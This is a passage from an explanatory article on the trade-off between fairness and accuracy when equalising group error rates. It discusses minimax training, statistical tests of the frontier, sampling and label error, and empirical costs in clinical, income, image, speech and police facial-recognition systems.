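After three updates the algorithm happens to land exactly on the minimax point, where the two groups' risks are equal in this example. It then marks both groups, moves back towards equal weights, finds nothing better and takes shorter and shorter steps. Giving the groups equal weight from the start, a common remedy for imbalanced data, would have left B's risk at 0.154.

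The name refers to the shape of the region of weights that keep one group's risk below the target. Moving from any point in this region straight towards full weight on that group stays within the region, so the region is star-shaped around that corner. The weights of the minimax point lie where all the groups' regions overlap. Shifting weight towards the groups that still miss the target moves into their regions, but it may leave another group's region, which a later update then has to correct.

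Martinez and colleagues tested APStar on randomly generated regions of this kind. It found the overlap every time, in far fewer steps on average than random search or the standard multiplicative weights method. They did not prove that it always converges, and they note that the updates could cycle in pathological cases. APStar can also miss the minimax point when no choice of weights picks it out. In the variant above with 0-1 loss, training yields only the two fixed rules, whose worst group risks are 0.28 and 0.20, while a random mixture of them gives both groups a risk of 0.18.

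Every update requires training a new model, which takes a lot of computation for large neural networks. The alternative is to estimate once how likely each outcome is within each group and how likely a person with given features is to belong to each group. The formula for models on the front then gives the model for any weights without retraining. In simulations with 4,000 and 9,000 training examples, a single shared model did better when features had the same relation to outcomes in both groups, because examples from each group improved predictions for the other. When that relation differed between the groups, neither approach was clearly better.

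### From the minimax point to equal risk

If the minimax model still has a gap, a designer who can use group membership can close it by reversing random predictions about the better-off groups. A group-blind designer has to search beyond the front, where positive weights cannot lead. Rearranging a formula from Liu and Molinari shows what is needed instead. For two groups, when the achievable pairs of risks form a convex set that includes some equal pair,

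lowest equal risk = max over t of min over h in H of [ t × R_A(h) + (1 − t) × R_B(h) ]

Here t can be any number, including a negative one. In the original worked example, the expression reaches its maximum of 0.29 at t = −1.25. When t is between zero and one, the expression never exceeds 0.24, the risk of B at the minimax point. To find the best equal-risk rule, training has to give A's errors a negative weight, which means rewarding the model for being wrong about members of A. If the best t is below zero or above one, part of the price is unnecessary harm.

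The last step is to compare the ordinary, minimax and equal-risk models on the test set. Validation risks are unsuitable for this because APStar keeps the model with the lowest worst-group risk on the validation set, and that low risk is partly luck. The gap between group risks on the test set also needs to be reported, since a model with equal risks in one sample seldom has exactly equal risks in another.

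### Estimating the lowest possible trade-off from soft labels

To tell how much of the measured difference comes from imperfect training, the analyst also needs an estimate of the best that any model could do. Sharma and colleagues estimate this limit using only each person's group and soft label, without training a classifier or looking at the features. The soft label is the probability C of a positive outcome for someone with that person's features and group.

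Soft labels are enough because the best fair rule, for the constraints they study, simply applies a separate threshold to C in each group. Their method has four stages:

1. Split the soft labels into two parts, and use one part to estimate the size of each group and how common positive outcomes are in it.
2. Pick a strength for the fairness constraint and convert it into a threshold for each group.
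3. On the other part of the data, estimate the error rate and the gap between groups that these thresholds produce.
4. Strengthen the constraint if the gap is too large, relax it if the gap has reversed, and repeat, halving the range of possible strengths each time.

The third stage estimates the error rate as the average chance that a prediction is wrong. It estimates each group's true positive rate as the sum of the soft labels above the threshold divided by the sum of all the soft labels in that group. The points visited in the fourth stage trace the lowest error for each size of gap.

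Sharma and colleagues cover two constraints, equal selection rates and equal true positive rates. They do not cover equal overall error, so their curves do not show the price of equal risk. They also assume a group-aware classifier, so if an analyst compares a group-blind model with their limit, the shortfall includes any accuracy the model loses by ignoring group membership.

For a group-aware model, soft labels could be used to estimate the price of equal risk more directly. That price depends only on each group's size and noise, and the average of min(c, 1 − c) over a group's soft labels c estimates the group's noise.

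The experiments used three kinds of soft label. The first dataset was artificial, with 100 normally distributed features, 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, and its true probabilities could be calculated exactly. For the second, Sharma and colleagues averaged the roughly 50 human annotations of each photograph in CIFAR-10H. No standard fairness dataset comes with soft labels, so they split the ten kinds of object in these photographs into two classes to create an outcome, and split them a different way to create two "groups". The third was the Adult income data, with probabilities from a logistic regression.

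Over five runs, the curve estimated by Sharma and colleagues lay below the curves of three methods for training or adjusting fair classifiers, and it varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, gave lower errors than their estimate under equal selection rates. No method should have lower error than the true limit, so one of the two estimates must be inaccurate there. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to MIFPO because it optimises a substitute objective that need not match the true limit.

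If an estimate of the limit lies below every trained model, that is only weak evidence that it is right, because an estimate that was far too low would also lie below them. The artificial data give stronger evidence because their soft labels are exact. On the other datasets, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the soft labels. If an image is ambiguous, with C at one half, 50 annotations will rarely split evenly, so the average of min(c, 1 − c) comes out near 0.44 instead of 0.50, which makes the limit look too low. An overconfident logistic regression would have the same effect.

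The theorems show that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if the soft labels are exact and the constraint's strength is fixed in advance. The search in the fourth stage chooses the strength from the data, so the guarantee does not yet cover the whole curve. Using a fixed grid of strengths would avoid this problem. The guarantees are also loose. The theorem requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part of the data alone to ensure with 95% probability that an estimated error rate is within one percentage point of the truth, although far fewer would normally be enough.

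### Sampling error

Ordinary test sets are much smaller. If a test set contains n members of a group and the model's error rate for them is e, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( e × (1 − e) / n )

With 200 people and an error rate of 0.24, the margin is about 0.06. In the worked example, the minimax rule leaves a gap of 0.04 between the groups. A test set of 1,000 people, with 800 from A and 200 from B, measures that gap with a margin of 0.065, so it cannot distinguish the gap from zero. The analyst would need about 5,400 people in the same proportions, or about 3,400 split equally between the groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

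The price is easier to measure than the gap. Both models make predictions for the same people, so only those whose predictions differ contribute to the estimate, and members of both A and B count. With the same 1,000 people, the margin is about 0.033 for the price of 0.154 and about 0.019 for the unnecessary part, 0.082. A designer with this test set could tell that going beyond the minimax point adds errors, but could not detect the gap that those errors are supposed to close.

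Small groups also show different error rates when their true rates are equal. If ten groups of 200 people all have a true error rate of 0.24, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average, by chance. A designer who equalises the observed rates will add errors to the groups that happened to have low rates in the sample, and the groups will rank differently in a new sample.

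Exact soft labels would remove most of this uncertainty. In group B of the worked example, min(C, 1 − C) is always either 0.25 or 0.20, so its average over 200 people has a margin of only 0.003. When we count mistakes instead, the randomness of each person's outcome adds to the margin and accounts for nearly all of the 0.06.

Limited training data also makes the trained model miss the point on the front that the designer chose. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses this for linear models with squared loss and two groups. At the chosen point, a small change in the model helps one group about as much as it hurts the other, after weighting. The weighted total risk therefore rises only with the square of the estimation error, while each group's own risk changes in proportion to the error. Collecting four times as much data from both groups cuts the increase in total risk to about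 a quarter, but only halves the typical shift of risk from one group to the other.

The shift can go either way. The paper proves, in a simplified setting with large samples, that a given group ends up with a lower risk than the designer intended nearly half the time. The other group's risk must then exceed the intended level by more, in weighted terms, than the first group's falls below it. Averaging over many training runs would hide this, but the people affected by a deployed model experience the result of only one run.

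A designer who looks at the whole estimated front before choosing a point on it may pick one that looks good only by luck. The paper addresses this with a bound that holds for all weights at once. With high probability, the group risks of every fitted model lie within a distance of their targets that shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. The bound contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so it describes how fast the estimates improve but doesn't give a margin of error for a particular dataset.

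The best way to fit the model depends on what the designer knows. A lender that has the characteristics of all its applicants but repayment records for only a few should fit each group separately, then combine the two fits using the known distributions of characteristics. When those distributions are unknown, minimising the weighted error on the sample directly is close to optimal, in that no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

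### Testing hypotheses about the frontier

Liu and Molinari turn questions about the frontier into statistical tests. They plot all achievable pairs of group risks as a region. When designers may randomise, this region is convex, so an analyst can reconstruct it from the lowest weighted sum of the two risks for every pair of weights, positive or negative. The analyst can estimate these sums from data without training a model for each pair of weights.

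One of the tests checks whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, which here accounts for the gap between the two groups' risks as well as the risks themselves. The improvements on an algorithm are all the pairs of risks that are no higher for either group and no further apart. If a straight line separates these pairs from the achievable region, no improvement is possible. If the data rule out such a line, a less discriminatory alternative exists. Unlike the test by Auerbach and colleagues, this one does not need a candidate replacement. A non-significant result does not show that the algorithm is efficient, because the sample may be too small to detect an improvement.

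Another test asks whether a designer should withhold group membership from the model. It multiplies the gap between the groups under A's best group-blind rule by the gap under B's best group-blind rule. In the worked example the product is

(0.08 − 0.36) × (0.20 − 0.24) = 0.0112

A positive product means the features are skewed. In the variant with 15% positive outcomes, the product is (0.08 − 0.28) × (0.20 − 0.16) = −0.008, so the features are balanced. Liang and colleagues showed that when features are balanced, withholding group membership makes every point on the frontier worse. The sign depends on the smaller gap, which is 0.04 in both cases, so a small sample may not be enough to determine whether the features are skewed or balanced.

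Liu and Molinari guarantee the tests' stated error rates only as the sample grows without limit, not for a fixed sample size. The tests also assume that features vary smoothly. For features that take only a few values, such as the two cells of the worked example, Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows everyone's outcome, but a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. If 30% of a group's outcomes are missing and a model is wrong about 20% of the rest, its error rate for the whole group could be anything from 14% to 44%. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out which frontiers are compatible with such data. For some measures of loss, they need no assumption about how the bank chose its borrowers. When the data show that an existing yes-or-no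 algorithm is off the frontier, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. To estimate one frontier instead of a range, they must assume that the recorded features explain who was selected and that people with any given features had some chance of selection.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Suppose that a share r of a group's labels is flipped at random, and that the model's true error rate is e. Where the label is right, the model appears wrong with probability e. Where the label is flipped, it appears wrong whenever it is really right, with probability 1 − e. The observed error rate is therefore

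(1 − r) × e + r × (1 − e) = r + (1 − 2r) × e

If a model has a true error rate of 0.08 in both groups, but a tenth of the labels are wrong in B and none in A, its error rate in B will appear to be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.164. A designer who equalises the observed rates by making A worse has to reverse a tenth of the predictions about A, in effect copying B's labelling errors into decisions about A. If A is 80% of the population, this adds nearly seven mistakes per hundred people. Nobody in B benefits, and an auditor with the same records would report that the groups are now equal, although A's true error rate is about twice B's.

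If the designer knows r, they can calculate the true rate as (observed rate − r) / (1 − 2r). Finding r usually means rechecking a random sample of records in each group. The correction also widens the margin of error, by a quarter when r is 0.1. Without the correction, more data of the same quality does not remove the bias, because the observed rate converges to 0.164. Wrong labels also bias estimates of noise, because they look the same as outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

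### When biased labels make a constraint improve accuracy

Martinez and colleagues assume that discrimination has not affected the labels. When it has, a fairness constraint can increase true accuracy while appearing to reduce it.

Now suppose groups A and B are identical. In each, 80% of people are in cell 1, where 10% have a positive outcome, and 20% are in cell 2, where 80% do. A is again 80% of the population, and the model may use group membership. Officials record a random half of B's positive outcomes as negative. In the records, only 40% of B's members in cell 2 are positive, so the trained model predicts "positive" for A's members in cell 2 and for no one in B.

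The rule catches two-thirds of A's positive cases and none of B's, so it fails a requirement that true positive rates, calculated from the records, be equal. The most accurate way to meet this requirement is to predict "positive" in cell 2 for both groups. Because officials lost B's positive cases at random, the recorded ones are still a fair sample, and the new rule catches two-thirds of them too.

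| Rule | Recorded error, A | Recorded error, B | Recorded error, everyone | True error, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the records | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| With equal true positive rates | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.120 |

Forcing error rates to be equal lowers accuracy by 0.008 when measured against the recorded outcomes, but raises it by 0.024 when measured against the true outcomes. By the second measure, the constrained rule is the most accurate rule possible. The constraint can raise accuracy here only because the rule is trained on recorded outcomes and evaluated on true ones.

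In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that requiring equal true positive rates can recover the most accurate classifier under several kinds of bias. These include negatively biased labels for a disadvantaged group, as in the example, and training data that contain too few of its positive cases. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Unlocking Fairness*. They varied the amount and type of bias under controlled conditions, and the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once they accounted for the bias when evaluating the models.

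Such a recovery depends on the most accurate rule having equal true positive rates across groups. In the original worked example, the best group-aware rule catches none of A's positive cases and 44% of B's, so the same constraint would reduce accuracy even if every label were correct. The recovery also depends on officials having overlooked positive cases at random. If they had mostly overlooked those in cell 2, the recorded positive cases would no longer represent the real ones.

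Equal risk would not have helped in this example. The rule trained on the records already satisfies it, with a recorded error of 0.12 in both groups, but the rule's true error for B is 0.24. If officials had lost 70% of B's positive cases, B's recorded error would have been 0.072, and equal risk would have required more recorded mistakes about B. Making those mistakes in cell 1 or cell 2 would look equally good in the records, but B's true error would rise to 0.281 with cell 1 and fall to 0.185 with cell 2.

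A designer needs evidence from outside the records to tell which situation they are in. In the example where half of B's positive cases are missing, investigators who re-examined the negative records would find that about 14 in every hundred of B's were really positive, and none of A's.

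## What equalising errors has cost in experiments

Few experiments directly report how much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates across groups. Many report each group's accuracy before and after applying a fairness method, which is often enough to work out which groups lost accuracy and whether any gained. The results range from no measurable loss to a loss of 17 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers chose to equalise and how they defined the groups.

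### Deaths in intensive care

The 17-point loss comes from the 2020 paper by Martinez and colleagues. They trained neural networks to predict from clinical notes whether intensive-care patients would die, using records from the Boston hospital that Chen and colleagues had studied. They divided the patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome (survived or died), and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

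| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group | Gap between best and worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Training on equal numbers from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax model | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax model, equalised further | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax model loses 13.3 points of average accuracy, and the worst-off group gains more than 50. As far as can be judged from trained models, this loss is necessary harm. For the last row, Martinez and colleagues applied a correction that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, which uses each patient's age and ethnicity to change some of the predictions. It lowered average accuracy by another 3.8 points without improving accuracy for the worst-off group. In the 2019 version of the experiment, which gives clear figures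 for each group, the same correction lowered accuracy for all eight groups, by between 0.1 and 11.8 points. On these figures, the 3.8 points lost through the correction were unnecessary, and they make up a little over a fifth of the total loss.

These numbers need a caveat, because the groups depend partly on whether the patient died. Among patients who died, accuracy is the share of deaths that the model predicted. Only 11.4% of all patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88.6% of the time. The ordinary model was hardly more accurate, and it predicted fewer than a quarter of the deaths. Most of the 13.3-point loss in accuracy therefore came from accepting more false alarms in order to catch more deaths, which a hospital might want to do even if all its patients were of the same age and ethnicity.

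The results differ when patients who died are combined with survivors of the same age and ethnicity. The following figures come from the 2019 results, weighted by group size. The "Pareto-fair" model is chosen by the 2019 rule, which selects the model on the Pareto front with the smallest gap between the eight original groups.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Ordinary training | Pareto-fair model | Pareto-fair model, equalised further |
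| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 55, non-white | 6.1% | 94.1% | 83.1% | 71.8% |
| Under 55, white | 14.2% | 94.6% | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Over 55, non-white | 14.7% | 88.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Over 55, white | 65.0% | 88.4% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

When groups are defined only by age and ethnicity, the Pareto-fair model is less accurate for every group than the ordinary model, and it widens the largest gap between groups from 6.4 points to 11.6. A designer who only wanted equal error rates across these four groups could have kept the ordinary model and reversed some predictions at random until accuracy was 88.2% in every group. This would have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, entirely by making predictions worse for some groups without improving them for any other. The resulting model would also have missed most of the deaths. Martinez and colleagues included the outcome in their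 group definitions because ordinary training produced such poor predictions for the patients who died.

They ran a similar experiment on photographs of skin lesions, treating the seven possible diagnoses as the groups. The minimax model raised accuracy on melanomas from 43.7% to 67.5% and lowered it on common moles, which made up 67% of the images, from 93.7% to 64.1%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to alarm someone with a harmless mole. The exchange has little to do with fairness between groups of people, since nobody knows their "group" until they have a diagnosis.

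### Income and credit

The Adult income data give a cleaner example because the two groups are women and men. Women make up 32.1% of the records. With ordinary logistic regression, Martinez and colleagues predicted correctly for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. The minimax version was correct for 91.9% of women and 81.0% of men. These changes are about as large as the variation between random splits, so the necessary loss of accuracy was close to zero. A minimax neural network was correct for 92.1% of women and 81.3% of men.

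Nearly 11 points still separated the two groups. To close the gap from there, a designer would have to bring women down to 81.3%, for example by reversing about one in eight of the predictions about them. Overall accuracy would fall by

0.321 × (92.1 − 81.3) = 0.321 × 10.8 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

All 3.5 points are unnecessary harm, because no prediction about a man would change. The figure is within the one to five points implied by Chen and colleagues' estimates of how much harder men's incomes are to predict.

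The correction that Martinez and colleagues actually applied reduced accuracy more. It aims for equalised odds rather than equal total error, and it lowered the minimax logistic model's accuracy from 91.9% to 76.0% for women and from 81.0% to 79.8% for men. Overall accuracy fell by almost six points, and the model became less accurate for women than for men. Reversing some predictions about women alone would have left both groups at about 81%.

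On a much smaller dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, most of the apparent gap in accuracy between women and men was probably chance. Ordinary logistic regression classified 70.7% of women and 71.2% of men correctly, averaged over five splits. But within individual splits the gap averaged 8.8 points, because each test set held only about 60 women.

### Image classifiers

Martinez and colleagues could trade one group's errors against another's, but Zietlow and colleagues found no such trade in 2022. On photographs of celebrities, they tested their penalty on unequal true positive rates, oversampling, and synthetic images from other researchers' methods. Averaged over 13 attributes, every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups compared with its own unconstrained baseline. Using the unconstrained classifier would therefore have avoided the whole loss.

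Their own method, g-SMOTE, makes extra training images by blending similar faces inside an image generator. With 10,000 original images, it raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points.

Zietlow and colleagues found a real trade-off when they defined groups by both gender and the correct answer. On the full set of 160,000 images, a version of g-SMOTE that focused on the worst-off group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. As in the intensive-care data, the groups with the worst accuracy were partly defined by their outcome, and ordinary training had favoured the more common answer, which reduced accuracy for those groups.

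*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark, NH-Fair, which tests 13 methods on four datasets of people's photographs, two of skin conditions and one of birds. Tan and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had made fairness methods look better than they were by comparing them with badly tuned models, so they spent over 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors to tune every method separately for each dataset. Their baseline was the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy observed for each group.

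A method passes their no-harm test if no group has a higher risk than under this baseline. They measured accuracy on five datasets, and on the two medical ones the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding up their results on the test data gives these counts:

| Compared with the tuned baseline | RandAugment | The other 12 methods together |
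| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither group does worse | 7 | 22 |
| The worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses | 0 | 9 |
| Both groups lose | 0 | 39 |
| The better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses | 0 | 13 |

The last column adds up to 83 because one method could not handle one of the datasets. By far the most common result was that both groups lost accuracy. After RandAugment, the most successful method was FSCL, which trains a model to represent images with the same label similarly, whichever group they come from. It passed on four of the seven datasets. Two methods never passed, including GapReg, which directly penalises gaps between groups. In recognising wavy hair in celebrity photographs, GapReg narrowed the gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%, and accuracy for the worse-off group fell from 83.8% to 83.2%.

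The 39 cases don't show how much accuracy must be given up to equalise error rates, because the tuned baseline was better for both groups. Only the nine cases in which the worse-off group gained and the other lost look like trade-offs on the Pareto front, where helping one group necessarily harms the other, and some of those could be improved too.

RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, randomly distorts training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the model learns to ignore such differences. Despite its perfect record on accuracy, average gaps in performance widened on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, where the task is to recognise ethnicity, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% while the gap between men and women grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Both groups gained, but someone who demands equal risk would have to consider the result worse.

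Occasionally a method improved accuracy and narrowed the gap at the same time. On Facet, where the task is to tell whether a person's face is visible, a method called LAFTR raised average accuracy from a carefully tuned baseline's 67.6% to 70.7% and worst-group accuracy from 64.3% to 68.6%, and narrowed the gap from 4.3 to 2.8 points. Successes on the bird photographs deserve less weight, because the groups there are land and water backgrounds, and Tan and colleagues found such gaps easier to close than gaps between groups of people.

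Fairness methods are harder to use when data is scarce, as Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) explain for medical images in *OxEnsemble*. Reliably measuring and correcting the differences between groups requires holding back some data, but every image held back is one fewer to train on, and this loss matters most for small groups. The paper's method trains several classifiers, holds back a different part of the data for each, and combines their votes. On three medical datasets, this gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than existing methods.

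### Large vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which take both images and text, on the same tasks without any further training. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. In recognising gender, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was right 97.3% of the time, with a gap of 0.9 points between white people and others. The tuned baseline was right 92.8% of the time, with a gap of 2.3 points. On wavy hair, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than the baseline (83.7% against 86.6%) and less equal (a gap of 7.6 points against 6.8).

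Larger models were more accurate on average, but the gaps between groups were not reliably smaller. Among three sizes of LLaVA-1.6, the average gap rose with size from 3.9 to 5.7 and then 7.3 points. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, it fell from 10.5 to 2.1 and then rose to 3.2. None of these comparisons forces error rates to be equal, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost by closing the gaps.

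A model can also have equal error rates across groups simply because it is bad at its task. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On one dataset, Ovis1.5 had the most equal rates of false matches across ethnic groups, but its error rate was 49%, close to chance, at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. On another dataset, the most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, also had the smallest difference between men and women.

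### Speech and language

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 accents of English, using 40 hours of conversation. The researchers adapted two families of speech models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss. Group-DRO instead applies the minimax idea, minimising the loss for whichever accent currently has the highest loss. A combined method adds these two objectives to two others meant to stop the model from relying on accidental patterns.

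| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group-DRO | Combined method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large | 26.7% (gap 30.1) | 33.3% (gap 37.6) | 24.1% (gap 30.8) |
| Whisper small | 32.9% (gap 39.4) | 38.3% (gap 41.9) | 30.3% (gap 45.1) |
| Seamless large | 29.4% (gap 43.3) | 28.1% (gap 36.0) | 27.1% (gap 37.6) |
| Seamless medium | 40.5% (gap 50.8) | 26.8% (gap 38.2) | 29.0% (gap 29.0) |

Each percentage is an average that weights every accent equally, and the gap is the difference in percentage points between the worst and the best accent. With Whisper, Group-DRO raised the average error at all five sizes tested and widened the gap at four of them. With Seamless, it lowered the average error and narrowed the gap. Whether Group-DRO appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends on the model it starts from. Neither result isolates the accuracy lost by equalising errors, because ordinary fine-tuning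 had clearly not found the best Seamless model.

Swain and colleagues describe the combined method as the most balanced. It lowered the average error at every size of Whisper, and they report that it helped every accent. But their figures show that at four of the five sizes, the accents with the lowest error improved more than those with the highest, which widened the gap between them. With Seamless the gap narrowed, though Urdu and Indian English did not benefit.

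A model can also become more equal in one respect and less equal in another. *InterCorrect* (2026) studies speech recognisers made by merging models for different demographic groups. Most versions narrowed the gaps between groups, but one that improved average performance widened the gaps between age groups and between socioeconomic groups.

Designers often cannot retrain a commercial language model or see its internal workings. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, get round this by prompting the model for probabilities. For a census record, for example, they prompt for the probability that the person earns over $50,000, and then for the probability of each race if the person does or does not. A small classifier trained on these probabilities can satisfy a constraint such as equalised odds without being given anyone's race when it makes a prediction. Xian and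 colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets and report favourable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. But a curve of total accuracy against the remaining gap between groups doesn't show which group lost accuracy, or whether any group gained.

### Why a public-policy study found almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from the intensive-care experiment. They studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases:

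- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings and similar housing in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- advice for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site

The first three came from work with public agencies. For the fourth, Rodolfa and colleagues used public data and imagined the programme.

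Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted need or problem. They measured fairness by comparing recall, also called the true positive rate, between groups. Without any correction, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in San Salvador the disparity between students who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%. The researchers then used past data to choose a threshold for each group that made recall equal and kept the total number selected the same. When they tested these thresholds on later data, disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

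When a programme has a fixed number of places, giving a place to one group means taking it from another. Some people in need in the better-served group lost help, and people with similar needs elsewhere received it. This was a transfer, unlike the levelling down in the income example. It lowered precision only slightly because people near the cut-off had similar chances of needing help. If 50 of the 500 places in Johnson County moved from people with a 50% risk to people with a 46% risk, the programme would reach two fewer people in need, and its precision would fall by 0.4 points.

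A tight budget also limits how much the error rate can change. With the number of places fixed at k, each correct selection that the programme loses becomes one false positive and one false negative. If precision falls by d, the number of mistakes rises by 2 × k × d. In San Salvador, with about 300,000 students, even a full point of precision would mean

2 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 200 extra mistakes

That is less than 0.07 percentage points of overall error. By contrast, the minimax model for intensive care had no limit on how many patients it could flag, and it caught more deaths but also raised many more false alarms. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where programmes have more places, or where the features predict need much less accurately for one group.

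Rodolfa and colleagues may have underestimated the loss of accuracy because their uncorrected list was not the best possible one. They used models trained to optimise measures other than precision and chose among them by precision in an earlier period, so a change of thresholds could improve the list by luck. The precision of a single list of 500 people also has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Comparing largely overlapping lists over several periods reduces this uncertainty, but the small size of the changes is stronger evidence that little accuracy was lost than the absence of a significant difference is.

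The study also did not test equal risk. A programme that can reach few people misses most of those in need, so each group's error rate stays close to its base rate. Suppose two groups are equally large and the programme can select one person in 30. Even selecting only people in need from the group with the higher base rate, and only people not in need from the other, would narrow the gap in error rates by less than seven points. If the base rates are ten points apart, no selection of that size can equalise the error rates, although equalising recall might involve almost no loss of accuracy.

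## What equalising errors has cost in systems in use

Rodolfa and colleagues tested their thresholds on past records. In September 2024, British police chiefs changed the threshold of a facial-recognition system already in use because it produced more false matches for some groups than for others. They reversed the change a month later. An official test of the same software shows roughly what each group stood to gain or lose.

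### A month with a stricter threshold

The system searches custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software scores every photograph in the national database for similarity to that face and returns the closest ones above a threshold. A trained operator looks through these candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million such photographs, and police make around 25,000 searches a month.

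A search produces a miss when the software fails to return a person's photograph that is in the database, and a false match when the person has no photograph there and the software returns somebody else's. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases misses.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council to describe how police adopted and then dropped a stricter threshold for facial recognition matches. A government-commissioned review had found that false matches were more likely for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered forces to use a threshold at which these differences were much smaller. The share of searches that returned at least one possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer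 leads, and the council restored the old setting. In the documents, the council acknowledged that the stricter threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share that return a possible match would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. A possible match may be the wrong person, so this isn't the number of suspects the police would fail to identify.

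### What each group gained and lost

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the software at several thresholds. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers (mostly actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

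| Threshold | Misses: Asian | Misses: Black | Misses: white | False matches: Asian | False matches: Black | False matches: white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

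At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, so the groups were equal on that error. But achieving this equality opened a gap in misses. The three groups' miss rates were within 0.7 percentage points of each other at 0.80. At 0.90 they were 11 points apart, and the rate was highest for Black people.

Most of the difference in false match rates between Black and white people can be removed with a relatively small rise in missed matches. Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the difference from 5.5 percentage points to 0.6 and raises the average miss rate from 1.0% to 2.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the rest of the difference but raises the average miss rate to 8.1%.

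The two errors also harm different people. A false match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database, usually someone from the same group as the person being searched for. If the person being searched for committed the crime, a miss may benefit them, and it harms victims and anyone the offender hurts later.

Whether a stricter threshold makes false matches more equal depends on the measure. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference between Black and white women's false match rates from 57 percentage points to 10, but increases the ratio from about 5 to almost 100 because white women's false matches nearly disappear. The "almost 100 times" figure in press reports comes from the 0.80 setting. The ratio is much lower at 0.70, even though 72% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else.

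Error rates can also differ widely within a broad ethnic category. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 5.3% for Asian men.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

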